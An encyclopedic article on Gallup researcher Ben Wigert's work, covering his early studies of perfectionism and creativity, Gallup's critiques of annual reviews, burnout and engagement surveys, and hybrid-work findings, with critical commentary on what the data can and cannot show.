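# Ben Wigert's career and workplace research at Gallup, including its surveys of AI at work

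## Education, career at Gallup and early research on creativity

Ben Wigert is an industrial-organizational psychologist who became director of research and strategy for workplace management at Gallup, the American polling and advisory firm. Industrial-organizational psychology is the scientific study of people's behavior at work, including hiring, motivation, leadership and how to measure job performance. Journalists who write about burnout, remote work or the morale of American employees rely heavily on Gallup's surveys, and many of the articles in which the firm reported them carry Wigert's byline. Between July 2024 and March 2025, Gallup published six pieces under his name, on subjects including hybrid teams and the reasons people change jobs. He has also commented on AI at work, though most of what Gallup publishes on that subject carries his colleagues' bylines.

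Wigert earned a bachelor's degree in psychology and human resource management at Hastings College in Nebraska. He then earned two master's degrees, one in industrial-organizational psychology and one in business administration, and a doctorate in industrial-organizational psychology at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. The university's faculty page, *Dr. Ben Wigert*, lists these degrees but gives no dates. He was still using an address in the university's psychology department in December 2012, when a journal published his study of perfectionism and creativity.

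At Gallup he first worked as lead researcher for the workplace management practice, before taking the director's post. In this first role, which combined research and consulting, he assessed what client organizations needed from their staff, designed strategies to raise performance, and led a team that studied how those needs were changing. He was also lead author of *Re-Engineering Performance Management*, Gallup's case for changing how employers set expectations and review work.

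He has stayed involved in academia. The university lists him as teaching human resource management in its executive MBA, and a second page, the University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Ben Wigert*, lists him at its Center for Collaboration Science. He has edited a textbook and reviewed papers for five journals. Both university pages still give his old title of lead researcher, so they are unreliable on his current work.

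It is unclear whether Wigert still holds the director's post. Gallup's author page for him was still up in September 2026, but the newest article on it was dated March 11, 2025. Before that, he had published every month or two. He may have stopped for reasons other than leaving, and neither Gallup nor Wigert seems to have announced a departure.

### Gallup's two businesses

Gallup is best known for public opinion polls, which it has run for more than 90 years. It also sells employers what it calls "Analytics & Advice That Empower Leaders", covering employee engagement, hiring, leadership development, wellbeing and, more recently, AI adoption. It offers courses for managers and certificates for coaches. Wigert works on this advisory side, although the public mostly learns of his work through news about surveys.

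One of the products is the Q12, a 12-item questionnaire that measures employee engagement, Gallup's term for employees' involvement in and enthusiasm about their work. The items include whether employees know what their employer expects of them and whether somebody at work cares about them. Employers pay to run the Q12 on their own staff. Gallup also tracks engagement across the US, and TechSpot's *Americans are losing enthusiasm for their jobs* (2026) dates that series to 2000, when 26% of employees counted as engaged.

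*U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years* (Harter, 2026) is one example of how the two businesses overlap. Jim Harter, a Gallup colleague of Wigert's, reported the fall, pointed to declines in clear expectations and in feeling cared about, and concluded that employers who bring in AI need good communication and supportive managers. Gallup measures and explains the problem, and it also sells help with engagement, managers and AI adoption. That is a good reason to separate what a survey measured from what the article about it recommends, including in Wigert's own articles, though it is not evidence that the numbers are wrong.

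Gallup draws respondents for its workforce surveys from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of US adults whom it surveys repeatedly. It began recruiting them in 2004, and Gallup (2022) put the active membership at 110,000. People can't volunteer for the panel. Gallup selects telephone numbers and postal addresses at random and invites the people it reaches, which keeps out the professional survey-takers who sign up for open online panels. Members without internet access can answer by mail or phone. Most surveys pay members, about $5 on average. Gallup also offers the panel to clients for market research and custom studies.

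The weakness is low participation. Gallup typically recruits about 10% of the people it approaches, and about 40% of the members it contacts answer a 15-minute survey that stays open for a week. A given result therefore includes roughly four in every hundred people originally approached, or fewer after accounting for members who have since quit. Quitting is more common among people under 30, people with no more than a high school education, and Black and Hispanic members.

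To compensate, Gallup weights the answers, counting some respondents more than others. Gallup says this brings the sample into line with the US population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. Weighting corrects for these traits but does much less for others. If people who ignore surveys are also more detached from their employers than others of the same age and schooling, Gallup will miss some of that detachment whatever weights it uses. Every survey firm has this problem, and a panel that recruits at random is still usually a safer basis for national figures than one anybody can join.

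### Perfectionism and creativity

Wigert's early research had nothing to do with panels. He studied creativity, mostly in students, together with Roni Reiter-Palmon, a psychologist at Omaha.

Psychologists define perfectionism as the tendency to set excessively high personal standards, and they usually distinguish two kinds. Adaptive perfectionists aim very high but allow themselves reasonable mistakes. Maladaptive perfectionists can hardly bear a mistake and care more about avoiding failure than about achieving anything. Earlier researchers had found that perfectionists showed little desire to be creative, but they had measured perfectionism with a single score. In *Perfectionism*, Wigert, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2012) thought the single score explained this finding. The questionnaire used in one of the earlier studies has three times as many maladaptive items as adaptive ones, so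 a combined total mostly measures worry. They also noticed that this study contained a positive correlation of .31 between high personal standards and a creativity scale, which the earlier researchers had not discussed.

They predicted that adaptive perfectionism would be associated with more creativity and maladaptive perfectionism with less. They surveyed 1,336 people online at two universities, one in the Midwest and one on the West Coast. Three quarters were women, and the average age was about 23. For a follow-up, they recruited 364 undergraduates at the Midwestern university, who earned extra course credit. Both groups answered questions about perfectionism. The larger group also completed six measures of creativity. The follow-up group wrote solutions to a story problem, and judges scored the solutions for quality and originality.

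The story is about Becky, a student with an old arrest for shoplifting, whose boss at a pizzeria hired her when nobody else would. Her roommate Jim works there too and has started stealing food. Becky feels she owes her boss the truth, but Jim is a good friend and needs the job to pay his share of the rent.

The table shows how each creativity measure correlates with adaptive perfectionism. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. The last column concerns the curved relationships discussed later.

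| Measure of creativity | Who judged | Correlation with adaptive perfectionism | Perfectionism score at which creativity peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with six statements about being creative | The student | .14 | No peak |
| Own place on a bell curve scaled like IQ | The student | .09 | 39.5 |
| How often the student had done 28 creative activities | The student | .04 (not significant) | 35.6 |
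| Own creativity in 21 domains, such as acting or chemistry | The student | .22 | 49.5 |
| Which of 34 creative activities the student had done in the past year | The student | .07 | No peak |
| Caption for an ambiguous photograph | 14 raters | .05 | 35.3 |
| Solution to Becky's problem: quality | Three judges | .12 | No peak |
| Solution to Becky's problem: originality | Three other judges | −.03 (not significant) | No peak |

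Six of the eight correlations are positive and statistically significant. Wigert and colleagues stress this consistent pattern, but the correlations are very small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 1.4% for the .12 correlation with solution quality and only about 5% even for the .22. With 1,336 people, a correlation as small as about .05 can be statistically significant. Wigert and colleagues wrote that the size of the samples probably accounts for the significance of many of the results, and they rejected any suggestion that adaptive perfectionism is "a primary driving force behind creativity".

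The two largest correlations come from students' opinions of their own creativity, and a person who reports high standards on one questionnaire may give flattering answers on the next. Where other people judged the work, the correlations were .05, .12 and −.03. Students with high adaptive scores wrote somewhat more complete and effective solutions to Becky's problem, but their solutions were no more original. That looks more like diligence than creativity in the everyday sense. The researchers guessed that perfectionists may avoid original ideas for fear of making a solution less practical.

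Adaptive perfectionism has two parts on this questionnaire, personal standards and a liking for organization. Wigert and colleagues reported that personal standards correlated with seven of the eight measures. One of those correlations, .08 with solution quality, looks doubtful. They mark it as significant, but in a sample of 364 a correlation has to reach about .10 to pass the usual significance test.

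The overall score for maladaptive perfectionism did not correlate with any of the creativity measures, so the prediction that it would hold creativity back failed, at least in its simple form. But the two kinds of perfectionism overlap (they correlate at .61), so the researchers also ran a regression, which estimates the link between each kind and creativity while holding the other constant. This showed a negative link between maladaptive perfectionism and two measures, the bell curve and the 21 domains. Among students with equally high standards, those who worried more about mistakes rated themselves as less creative. Both measures are self-ratings, and the two kinds of perfectionism together accounted for only 2% of the variation in one and 7% in the other.

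The most quotable result is the inverted U, the idea that high standards help up to a point and then start to hurt. To look for it, Wigert and colleagues fitted curves of the form

creativity = a + bP + cP²

where P is a student's adaptive perfectionism score, counted from the average. If c is negative, the curve rises and then falls, with its peak at P = −b/(2c). They found this shape for four of the eight measures.

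The average perfectionism score was 31.8, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 8.5, so the peak for the photo captions and the 28 activities is only a little above average. If the scores followed a normal bell curve, about a third of the students were already past it. The peak for the 21 domains is two standard deviations above average, which would leave perhaps 25 of the 1,336 students past it, hardly enough to tell a real fall from a levelling-off. The researchers had not predicted the curves, and neither score from the follow-up produced one. The pattern is interesting and should be tested again, but it is weak evidence for advising anyone to lower their standards.

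Correlations among students can show that two traits tend to go together in similar people at one point in time, but not that raising a person's standards would make that person more creative. Success in creative work might raise people's standards, or conscientiousness might increase both. The study also didn't measure creativity on the job, where managers, budgets and deadlines affect what people produce.

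### Defining a problem before solving it

Ten years later, when he was well established at Gallup, Wigert published an experiment that bears more directly on causes. It deals with problem construction, in which people work out what the problem is before they try to solve it. Reiter-Palmon, Mumford and colleagues, in *Problem Construction and Creativity*, had treated this as the proposed first step in creative problem solving. Reiter-Palmon and Murugavel (2018), in *The Effect of Problem Construction on Team Process and Creativity*, had extended the research from individuals to student teams.

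The step matters most when a problem is ill-defined, meaning that the goal is open. Someone could read Becky's situation, for example, as a question of how to protect the owner from theft, save a friendship, or keep up with the rent, and each reading leads to different solutions. A person who immediately accepts the most obvious reading rules out most of the others without noticing.

Divergent thinking produces many possibilities, and convergent thinking narrows them down by comparing, combining and choosing. Advice on creativity tends to favor divergent thinking, telling people to write down as many ideas as possible and put off judgment. In *The utility of divergent and convergent thinking*, Wigert, Murugavel and Reiter-Palmon (2022) tested whether divergent thinking is enough when people are defining a problem. They asked participants to find a creative solution to an ill-defined problem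 under four conditions, which differed in how the instructions combined divergent and convergent thinking.

Participants produced more creative solutions when they followed a divergent method with a convergent one than when they used divergent methods alone. For Becky's problem, that would mean listing many ways to restate it, then choosing one, such as "How can Becky stop the thefts without Jim losing his job?", before looking for solutions.

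Because the researchers set the instructions, they could attribute differences in the solutions to those instructions more confidently than any correlation between traits allows. The better solutions came from doing both steps, so the result gives no reason to skip the divergent one. It is evidence against ending a brainstorm with a long list and no decision about which problem the group is trying to solve. Only a workplace test could show whether the advantage would hold in a real meeting, where the most senior person often decides what the problem is.

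## Performance management, employee engagement and burnout

At Gallup, Wigert has studied real workplaces, mostly through surveys rather than experiments. His argument there has changed little since 2017. He says that when people work badly, burn out or stop caring about their jobs, the cause is usually how their employers manage them.

### The case against the annual review

Performance management is how an employer sets expectations, gives feedback, and reviews and rewards work. Many companies do much of this at a single annual meeting, where a manager gives an employee a score that affects their pay. Wigert and Harter (2017) called such systems "broken" in *Re-Engineering Performance Management*. In Gallup's surveys, only 14% of employees strongly agreed that their reviews inspired them to improve, 29% that the reviews were fair, and 26% that they were accurate.

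These figures sound worse than they are because they count only people who strongly agree, as do many of the percentages in Gallup's workplace articles. The 29%, for example, leaves out people who agreed, but not strongly, that a review was fair.

Wigert and Harter think annual reviews fail partly because they come too late. In their survey, 48% of employees had a formal review once a year and 26% had one less often, so a person might hear in December about a mistake from March. Managers also remember the most recent months best. Employees learn little from a score of 3 out of 5 about what to do differently, and many get defensive. If their pay depends on the score, they think about the money and listen less to the advice.

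Bias is a more serious problem. Wigert and Harter cite a study by Scullen, Mount and Goff, who attributed 62% of the variation in ratings to the rater's biases and only 21% to performance. This is better evidence against ratings than the survey answers, since an unpopular review could still be accurate. Some employers try to stop managers from being too generous by making them rank their staff against each other. Wigert and Harter describe one manager who got around this by having his employees take turns at the bottom, so that nobody ranked last often enough to be fired.

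The two researchers would keep reviews but want managers to act more like coaches, starting with an agreement between manager and employee on what the job requires. Only half of employees clearly knew what their employer expected of them, and 41% strongly agreed that their job description matched their work. Just 30% strongly agreed that their manager involved them in setting goals, and those employees were 3.6 times as likely as others to be engaged.

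After that, the manager should give each employee some form of coaching at least once a week. The table shows how often employees got feedback in practice and how many in each group were engaged.

| Feedback from manager | Share of employees | Share of that group who were engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 7% | 47% |
| A few times a week | 19% | 39% |
| A few times a month | 27% | 37% |
| A few times a year | 28% | 27% |
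| Once a year or less | 19% | 15% |

Talking with employees more often is not enough to improve their performance. Wigert and Harter cite Kluger and DeNisi, who found in 1996 that feedback made performance worse in a third of the studies they examined. The conversations should therefore have a clear purpose and focus mainly on what the employee can do next. Managers also have to adapt to each employee, because some will feel micromanaged by frequent contact.

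Wigert and Harter also want managers to hold employees to their goals. Only 40% of employees strongly agreed that their manager did this. They recommend at least two formal progress reviews a year, in which the manager combines performance data, personal judgment and the employee's individual goals. The reviews should cover what the employee achieved alone, contributed to the team and did for customers.

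The link between feedback and engagement in the table does not establish that weekly coaching makes employees more engaged. Enthusiastic employees may seek out their managers more, and managers who talk to staff every day are probably better in other ways too. In the same kind of comparison, employees who had had a formal review in the past year were 40% more likely to be engaged than those who had not. That fits the advice to keep reviews, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that annual reviews make employees feel disengaged.

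### Burnout as a management problem

In 2018 Wigert and Sangeeta Agrawal, a research manager at Gallup, began a three-part series on burnout, meaning exhaustion and detachment caused by lasting stress at work. *Employee Burnout, Part 1* drew on a study of nearly 7,500 full-time employees. Of these, 23% felt burned out at work very often or always, and another 44% sometimes did. The headline figure of about two-thirds combines both groups, but the 23% is more useful, since plenty of people with tolerable jobs might answer "sometimes".

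The series covered 15 workplace factors that correlated highly with burnout. The five with the highest correlations were:

- Unfair treatment, such as favoritism or unfair pay. Employees who strongly agreed that they often experienced it were 2.3 times as likely to have a high level of burnout.
- An unmanageable workload.
- Lack of clarity about the role.
- Lack of communication and support from the manager. Employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported them were about 70% less likely to burn out regularly.
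- Unreasonable time pressure. Employees who often or always had enough time for their work were 70% less likely to experience high burnout.

Wigert and Agrawal call these factors causes, but they had only correlations. Burned-out people may judge their managers more harshly, and somebody exhausted by illness or a new baby may find an ordinary workload unmanageable. The article is also inconsistent about consequences, saying in one place that burned-out employees are 2.6 times as likely to be looking for another job and in another that they are 2.6 times as likely to leave. Wigert's later work on detachment shows that these are very different things.

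Wigert treats burnout as mainly a management problem because employers control most of the conditions on the list. In a later article, *Employee Burnout*, he gave higher figures (28% burned out very often or always, and 76% at least sometimes) and called it a myth that shorter hours alone would solve the problem. According to Gallup's *How to Prevent Employee Burnout*, the risk rises considerably with hours, but how people experience their workload matters more. Engaged employees who work 45 hours or more a week are far less likely to burn out than other employees who work the same hours. In *Battling Change Fatigue With Gallup's Ben Wigert*, a podcast interview for the office-furniture company Steelcase, he objected that telling people to take time off or plan better only hands the problem back to them.

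It is less clear how much of this a team's manager can fix. A manager can listen and explain priorities, but often can't hire more people, raise pay or move a deadline that a client has set. Wigert's claim is most convincing if "management" means the whole employer, in which case training team managers would solve only part of the problem.

The World Health Organization classifies burnout as an "occupational phenomenon" with three dimensions: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and a declining sense of competence. Gallup cites this definition, but its main figures come from asking how often people feel burned out. People could therefore answer "very often" when they are only tired, or "never" when they are cynical about their jobs but well rested.

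Christina Maslach, the psychologist behind the standard academic questionnaire on burnout, measures its three dimensions separately. She and Michael Leiter trace burnout to mismatches between people and their jobs in workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. Wigert's list of causes overlaps a good deal with theirs, so his emphasis on working conditions is fairly conventional, though he puts more weight on the immediate manager than they do.

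Burnout is related to low engagement but distinct from it. Gallup found that actively disengaged employees, the most negative group, were four times as likely to feel burned out very often or always. But at the end of 2025, 31% of American women in full-time jobs felt burned out that often, compared with 23% of men, even though women's engagement was six percentage points higher.

### The Great Detachment and change fatigue

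By 2024 Wigert was describing a similar problem across the whole American workforce. Gallup uses the term "Great Detachment" for workers staying in jobs they feel disconnected from. Berger (2024), in *Welcome to ‘The Great Detachment’*, quoted Wigert using the term that July, after Gallup had surveyed more than 19,800 adults. About half of employees (51%) were looking for a new job or watching for one. Wigert said frustrated people were staying because less hiring and higher inflation had made leaving riskier.

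Wigert and Tatel set out the full argument in *The Great Detachment* in December. Two weeks later, Wigert and Pendell brought the main figures together in *7 Workplace Challenges for 2025*: engagement was at an 11-year low and job seeking was at its highest since 2015, yet quit rates had not risen.

Gallup has reported two different lows for employee engagement. Harter's *Anemic Employee Engagement Points to Leadership Challenges* gave an 11-year low of 30%, while his *U.S. Employee Engagement Sinks to 10-Year Low* gave a 10-year low of 31% for 2024, the same as in 2014. The 30% figure presumably comes from a single survey during the year and the 31% figure from the annual average.

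Wigert and Tatel blame several changes since the pandemic: constant reorganization, remote and hybrid work, more demanding customers, employees who expect more from a job, and the performance management practices Wigert had criticized in 2017. They report that 73% of employees said their organization had gone through disruptive change in the past year. Among managers, 69% said employees had taken on extra responsibilities and 46% reported budget cuts. The share of employees who felt connected to their organization's mission fell from 38% in March 2021 to 30% in February 2024.

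In the Steelcase interview, Wigert called the result "change fatigue". He said leaders were asking teams to do more with less while high turnover filled those teams with people still learning the job. He was most worried about managers. Engagement normally rises with seniority, but Gallup was finding managers less engaged than the people who reported to them, with worse work-life balance and a stronger desire to leave. Wigert thought they were caught between leaders who wanted changes carried out and employees who wanted more from their jobs.

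Change fatigue is an interpretation that Wigert said came from his consulting as well as his data. In the survey behind it, employees who had experienced more disruption were more likely to feel burned out. Disruption could plausibly cause burnout, but exhausted people may also find ordinary changes more disruptive.

Gallup's global data offers some support for the idea that workers become unhappy when they feel stuck in their jobs, since active disengagement was more common where jobs were hard to find. Wigert and Pendell offer this only as "a plausible explanation". It can't explain how the American decline began, because engagement started falling around 2021, during the Great Resignation, when many workers were leaving for better jobs. A weak job market may later have kept unhappy workers in place, but many of them must have first become unhappy for some other reason.

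Engagement has since fallen further. Harter (2026), in *U.S. Employee Engagement Declines From 2020 Peak*, put the average for 2025 at 31%. In October 2026, Harter reported that 29% of employees were engaged in the third quarter, down two points from the second, and another 18% were actively disengaged. According to *U.S. employee engagement falls to 29%, lowest since 2011, Gallup finds* (2026), the survey ran from August 5 to 19 and included 21,648 adults, with a margin of error of about one point. A two-point drop is larger than chance would usually produce between surveys of that size.

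The share who strongly agreed that they knew what was expected of them dropped from 49% in the first half of 2026 to 46%. The share who felt that someone at work cared about them dropped from 40% to 37%, compared with 47% in March 2020. Both results fit Wigert's diagnosis. However, engagement of 29% is within the range that used to be normal. TechSpot puts engagement between 26% and 30% from 2000 through 2013, which makes the 2020 peak of 36% more unusual than the current level.

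### Criticism of the Q12 and Gallup's reply

All these studies measure engagement with the Q12. Academic critics, including the Dutch psychologist Wilmar Schaufeli, argue that the Q12 overlaps heavily with job satisfaction. This is plausible because two of the items cover whether someone encourages employees' development and whether their opinions count, which are features of a decent job more than signs of enthusiasm.

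The wording also makes some of Wigert's results partly circular. In the 2017 report, employees who could link their goals to the organization's goals were 3.5 times as likely to be engaged. But feeling connected to the organization's mission or purpose is one of the 12 items used to measure engagement. People who strongly agree with one statement will tend to agree with the other, which raises their engagement score whether or not they work with more enthusiasm.

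Gallup's main reply is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, in which Harter compares engagement with business results, including profitability, productivity, staff turnover, customer engagement and safety. It covers more than 112,000 business units and 2.7 million employees in 96 countries, according to Gallup's *Jim Harter, Ph.D*. The trade article *Only 31% of Workers are Engaged on the Job* gives a figure of 183,806 units for a newer version. In Axios' *American workers' enthusiasm for their jobs falls to a 10-year low* (2025), Harter summed up the finding by saying that organizations whose people have clear roles, feel cared about and think their opinions count "tend to produce more".

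This is good evidence that the Q12 is related to how a business performs. It doesn't show that engagement differs from satisfaction, because satisfied employees might produce the same results. To show a difference, Gallup would need to find that the Q12 predicts profit or turnover better than a simple question about satisfaction does. The distinction may not matter to an employer who only wants a useful survey, but it should matter to a psychologist studying cause and effect.

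The meta-analysis also partly answers the objection that surveys taken at one time can't show cause. Its measures of profit and turnover, unlike Wigert's burnout figures, don't depend on the mood of the person filling in a questionnaire. But a profitable branch can afford more staff and better pay, so success may raise engagement. A 2010 study by Harter and colleagues followed business units over time and found that employees' perceptions predicted later results more strongly than results predicted later perceptions. That favors Gallup's view, but a strong local economy, for example, could still improve both.

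Wigert and Tatel claim more than this evidence supports. They write that raising clarity of expectations to the level of the best organizations can increase profitability by 9%, and that a better connection to the mission can reduce turnover by 32%. Only an experiment could properly support such forecasts, such as one in which randomly chosen managers learned to set clearer expectations and Gallup compared their teams with the rest.

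Gallup can't use a meta-analysis by its own chief scientist, however large, to answer the complaint that it sells the remedy. Independent researchers would have to repeat the work. Readers can still check how Gallup groups and presents its results. In a separate survey of 717 people who had recently quit, which Berger also reported, 30% said better pay or benefits might have kept them, the most common answer. Gallup put most of the other answers, including opportunities for promotion, under day-to-day management. Management looked like a bigger reason for leaving than pay partly because Gallup counted so many different complaints under it.

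## Remote and hybrid work

When the pandemic sent office workers home in March 2020, Gallup began surveying American employees more often, and Wigert started writing about where people work as well as how employers manage them. Much as he had with burnout, he concluded that location matters, but less than management does.

### How Gallup counts remote workers

Gallup counts a job as remote-capable if the employee says it could be done from home at least part of the time. Bus drivers and most nurses therefore don't appear in its main figures on remote work. In *Returning to the Office*, Wigert and Agrawal estimated in 2022 that about 56% of full-time employees, more than 70 million people, had remote-capable jobs.

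Gallup then sorts these employees by the share of their working time they spend away from the employer's site. "Exclusively remote" means all of it, "hybrid" means at least 10% but less than 100%, and "on-site" means less than 10%. Someone who works from home one afternoon a week and someone who visits the office once a month both count as hybrid.

Gallup also asks where employees expect to work long term and where they would prefer to work. The table combines Wigert and Agrawal's June 2022 survey of 8,090 remote-capable employees with the latest figures from Gallup's *Hybrid Work*. The 2019 figures come from Harter and Wigert's *The Post-Pandemic Workplace*.

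| Remote-capable employees | On-site | Hybrid | Exclusively remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they worked, 2019 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Where they worked, June 2022 | about 20% | 49% | about 30% |
| Where they worked, August 2026 | 21% | 54% | 25% |
| Where they expected to work, June 2022 | about 20% | 55% | about 20% |
| Where they expected to work, May 2026 | 23% | 52% | 25% |
| Where they wanted to work, June 2022 | about 6% | 60% | 34% |
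| Where they wanted to work, November 2025 | 6% | 61% | 33% |

Expectations proved a good guide. In 2021 Gallup used them to forecast that office traffic would settle 37% below its 2019 level, and two years later *The Future of the Office Has Arrived*, by Wigert, Harter and Agrawal, reported that it had. The three also thought that neither a full return to the office nor a general move to remote work was likely, which still looks right, with the federal government as the main exception. *Hybrid Work in Retreat*, a 2025 Gallup article by Ryan Pendell, put the hybrid share of federal employees at 28%, down from 61% in late 2024, after the Trump administration ended remote work for most of them.

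The 54% hybrid figure covers only employees with remote-capable jobs, though Gallup's own page at one point applies it to all US employees. Only about half of US employees have such jobs, so roughly 27% of the whole workforce is hybrid. Estimates of remote work also depend heavily on how it is defined. The economist Christos Makridis, in *How Remote Workers Are Counted Changes Results*, describes a Gallup-partnered survey from late 2020 in which 31.6% of workers always worked from home, while 53.5% had done so at least once in the past month. The government's figure at the time was only about 20%, mainly because its survey asked about working from home due to the pandemic.

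Workers also moved between arrangements a good deal while the totals stayed steady. Makridis (2026), in *Measuring the Ins and Outs of Remote Work*, followed full-time workers from 2019 to 2025 and found that people left hybrid arrangements more readily than on-site or remote ones.

### Location, engagement and who sets the schedule

In *The Advantages and Challenges of Hybrid Work*, Wigert and White asked hybrid workers in the same 2022 sample about their experience. Workers most often mentioned better work-life balance, more efficient use of time, control over their hours and location, less burnout and higher productivity. They less often complained of problems such as missing equipment, weaker ties to the organization's culture and poorer collaboration. They mostly went to the office to see colleagues and managers, and stayed home for work they could do alone.

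Remote-capable employees who work on-site have consistently been less engaged than those with some flexibility, but the gap has narrowed. In February 2022, *The Four Essential Dynamics of Hybrid Work*, by Brecheisen, Truscott-Smith and Wigert, put engagement at 37% for both remote and hybrid workers and 30% for on-site workers. By August 2026 the figures were 32% for remote workers, 31% for hybrid and 28% for on-site. The share of workers who were "thriving", Gallup's term for people who rate their lives highly, was nearly the same in all three groups (53% of remote workers, 55% of hybrid and 54% of on-site), although Gallup says flexible workers are more likely to be thriving.

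People with flexible jobs may be more engaged because their jobs are better in other ways. Makridis and Schloetzer (2024), in *From Crisis to Norm*, found that remote workers were more satisfied and less inclined to quit, but that these links disappeared once the analysis accounted for pay practices, human resources policies and relationships with managers. That weakens the case that flexibility causes engagement, though it fits Wigert's emphasis on managers.

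Wigert's figure for the importance of managers is uncertain because he has reported it in two ways. In 2023, he and his colleagues wrote that having an effective manager was four times as important to engagement and wellbeing as where a person worked. A year later, he and Agrawal wrote that an effective manager leads to engagement and wellbeing four times as high. The first statement compares the influence of managers with that of work location, while the second compares employees who have effective managers with those who don't. It is unclear which comparison Gallup calculated.

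He has been more consistent about who should set the schedule. In Gallup's *Coordinating Hybrid Work Schedules*, which he wrote with Harter and Agrawal in 2022, 46% of hybrid employees were engaged when their team decided its hybrid policy together. Only 13% had this arrangement, and by May 2025 the share was 11%. Engagement tended to be highest among people who spent two or three days a week on site, but this pattern disappeared when the employer required attendance.

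As with frequent feedback, good managers may explain much of this link. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people like having a say. In Pendell's article, 91% of employees whose teams set their schedules thought their policy was fair, as did 91% of those who set their own, compared with 73% of those whose employer decided.

Gallup prefers team-set schedules to complete individual freedom. Employees who set their own hybrid schedules were 76% more likely than those on team-set schedules to name burnout or fatigue as their greatest challenge. Gallup's *Hybrid Work and Productivity* (2026) puts this result under a heading about autonomy increasing burnout, which overstates the finding, because a person with few other complaints may name fatigue as the greatest challenge without being especially tired.

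### The team charter

In *How to Boost Productivity in Hybrid Teams* (July 2024), Wigert and Agrawal reported that 48% of the 2,877 hybrid workers they surveyed were on teams that had never discussed a plan, even informally, for working together. Most had a company policy, but people can't tell from a rule such as "three days a week in the office" whether their colleagues will be there or what they should do together.

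They recommend that each team write a charter covering its mission, goals, strengths and ways of working, including when people are available and what they do on site. They also recommend that the team then meet regularly to discuss how the arrangement is going, and that the employer train both managers and staff in hybrid work. Only 21% of hybrid workers had received such training, and 28% of hybrid managers had learned to lead a hybrid team.

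As an invented example, take five people who run the payroll for a hospital. The hospital requires two days a week on site and leaves the rest to them. Their charter might look like this:

| Part of the charter | What the team agrees |
|---|---|
| Mission | Pay the hospital's 3,000 staff the right amount on the right day. |
| Goal | Cut corrections after payday from 40 a month to 20 by December. |
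| Strengths | Priya knows the union contracts best, so she handles overtime disputes. Tom is patient with angry callers, so he takes complaints. |
| Availability | Everyone answers messages between 10 and 3. Anyone away for more than an hour marks the shared calendar and names a stand-in. |
| Days on site | Everyone comes in on Tuesday and Wednesday. |
| Use of those days | The team goes through last month's errors together, trains its newest member and meets with the manager. Routine data checks wait for days at home. |
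| Review | The team has a short check-in every Monday. Once a month it also discusses whether the charter is working. |

At the first monthly review, somebody points out that payroll closes on Wednesdays, so everyone commutes in and then works silently with headphones on. The team swaps Wednesday for Thursday, which gives them a second useful day together without changing the hospital's rule.

Among workers whose teams had a plan, 67% reported regular check-ins, 62% had guidelines on when to be available, and 50% had guidelines on how to announce an absence. Just 29% had guidelines on what to do while on site, the practice most strongly linked with engagement of those Wigert and Agrawal examined. Guidelines on availability and absences had the strongest links with collaboration.

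Workers whose teams had a plan were 2.2 times as likely to say their organization's hybrid policy had an extremely positive effect on collaboration. They were also 66% more likely to be engaged and 29% less likely to be burned out. (If 24% of workers without a plan were engaged, for example, about 40% of those with one would be.) Regular review was similarly linked to engagement, but 42% of workers with a plan discussed hybrid teamwork once a year or less.

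Wigert and Agrawal write that having a plan "results in" these differences. Wigert went further in an interview with Fortune, saying, "The simple act of creating a plan together is going to improve teamwork" (Burleigh, 2024, *Most hybrid workers aren't trained to work effectively*). His survey can't show that planning improves teamwork, since well-run teams are more likely to write a plan. Burleigh also attributed the 2.2 figure to training, whereas Wigert and Agrawal had attributed it to the plan.

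The article's main results don't measure productivity, despite its title. A Gallup newsletter about the study described the best hybrid teams as those with high engagement and effective collaboration, both of which Gallup assessed by asking workers. A charter is still sensible, because a team could write one in an afternoon and a good one would at least keep people from commuting to an empty office.

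### Five years of change

In March 2025, Harter and Wigert used more than 400,000 surveys of US employees to describe 12 changes in the workplace since the pandemic began. In March 2020, 70% of remote-capable employees had switched to working entirely from home. Five years later, 55% were hybrid, 26% exclusively remote and 19% on-site.

Many of the other changes were for the worse. The share of employees who were thriving fell from 60% in 2019 to 50% in 2024, and only 28% strongly agreed that they were proud of what their organization sold or provided. Among remote-capable workers forced to return to the office, the share who felt respected at work dropped from 46% to 35% in 2022.

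Harter and Wigert concluded that people could do many jobs more independently than employers had assumed, but that physical distance had also created "mental distance" between employees and employers, putting mental health and customer service at risk. They wanted employers to rely on managers to close that mental distance. Nearly eight in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged, regardless of how many days they spent in the office. Remote workers seem to get less feedback, though. In data from 2020 and 2021, Brecheisen and colleagues had found that 42% of fully remote employees got weekly feedback from their manager, compared with 55% of those who never worked remotely.

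The idea of mental distance has some support, since fully remote workers felt less connected to their organization's mission than hybrid workers did. But it doesn't explain the general fall in engagement well, because engagement has kept falling since mid-2022 while work locations have barely changed. Distance from the workplace also can't explain the low engagement of employees whose jobs can't be done from home, who were the least engaged group in August 2026, at 27%.

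### The Trip.com trial

*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) offers stronger evidence about cause. It reports on a randomized trial that Trip.com, a travel company Liang co-founded, ran in Shanghai from August 2021 to January 2022. The trial included 1,612 graduate employees in engineering, marketing and finance, 395 of them managers. Employees born on odd-numbered days of the month could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while those born on even-numbered days had to come in all week. Because birth dates are unrelated to employees' ambition or the quality of their managers, the two groups should have differed only by chance before the trial began.

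Over the six months, 7.2% of the office group quit, compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group, a reduction of one-third. The size of the effect is uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 4.7 percentage points. Job satisfaction was also higher in the hybrid group, at 8.2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 7.8 in the office group.

The improvement came from non-managers, whose quit rate was 5.3% with hybrid work and 8.6% without it. Managers' rates were about 3% either way. Among women, the quit rate fell from 9.2% to 4.2%, while the one-point drop among men was not statistically significant. The four-point difference between the two effects has a margin of error of about five points, so it is unclear whether hybrid work reduces quitting more among women than among men.

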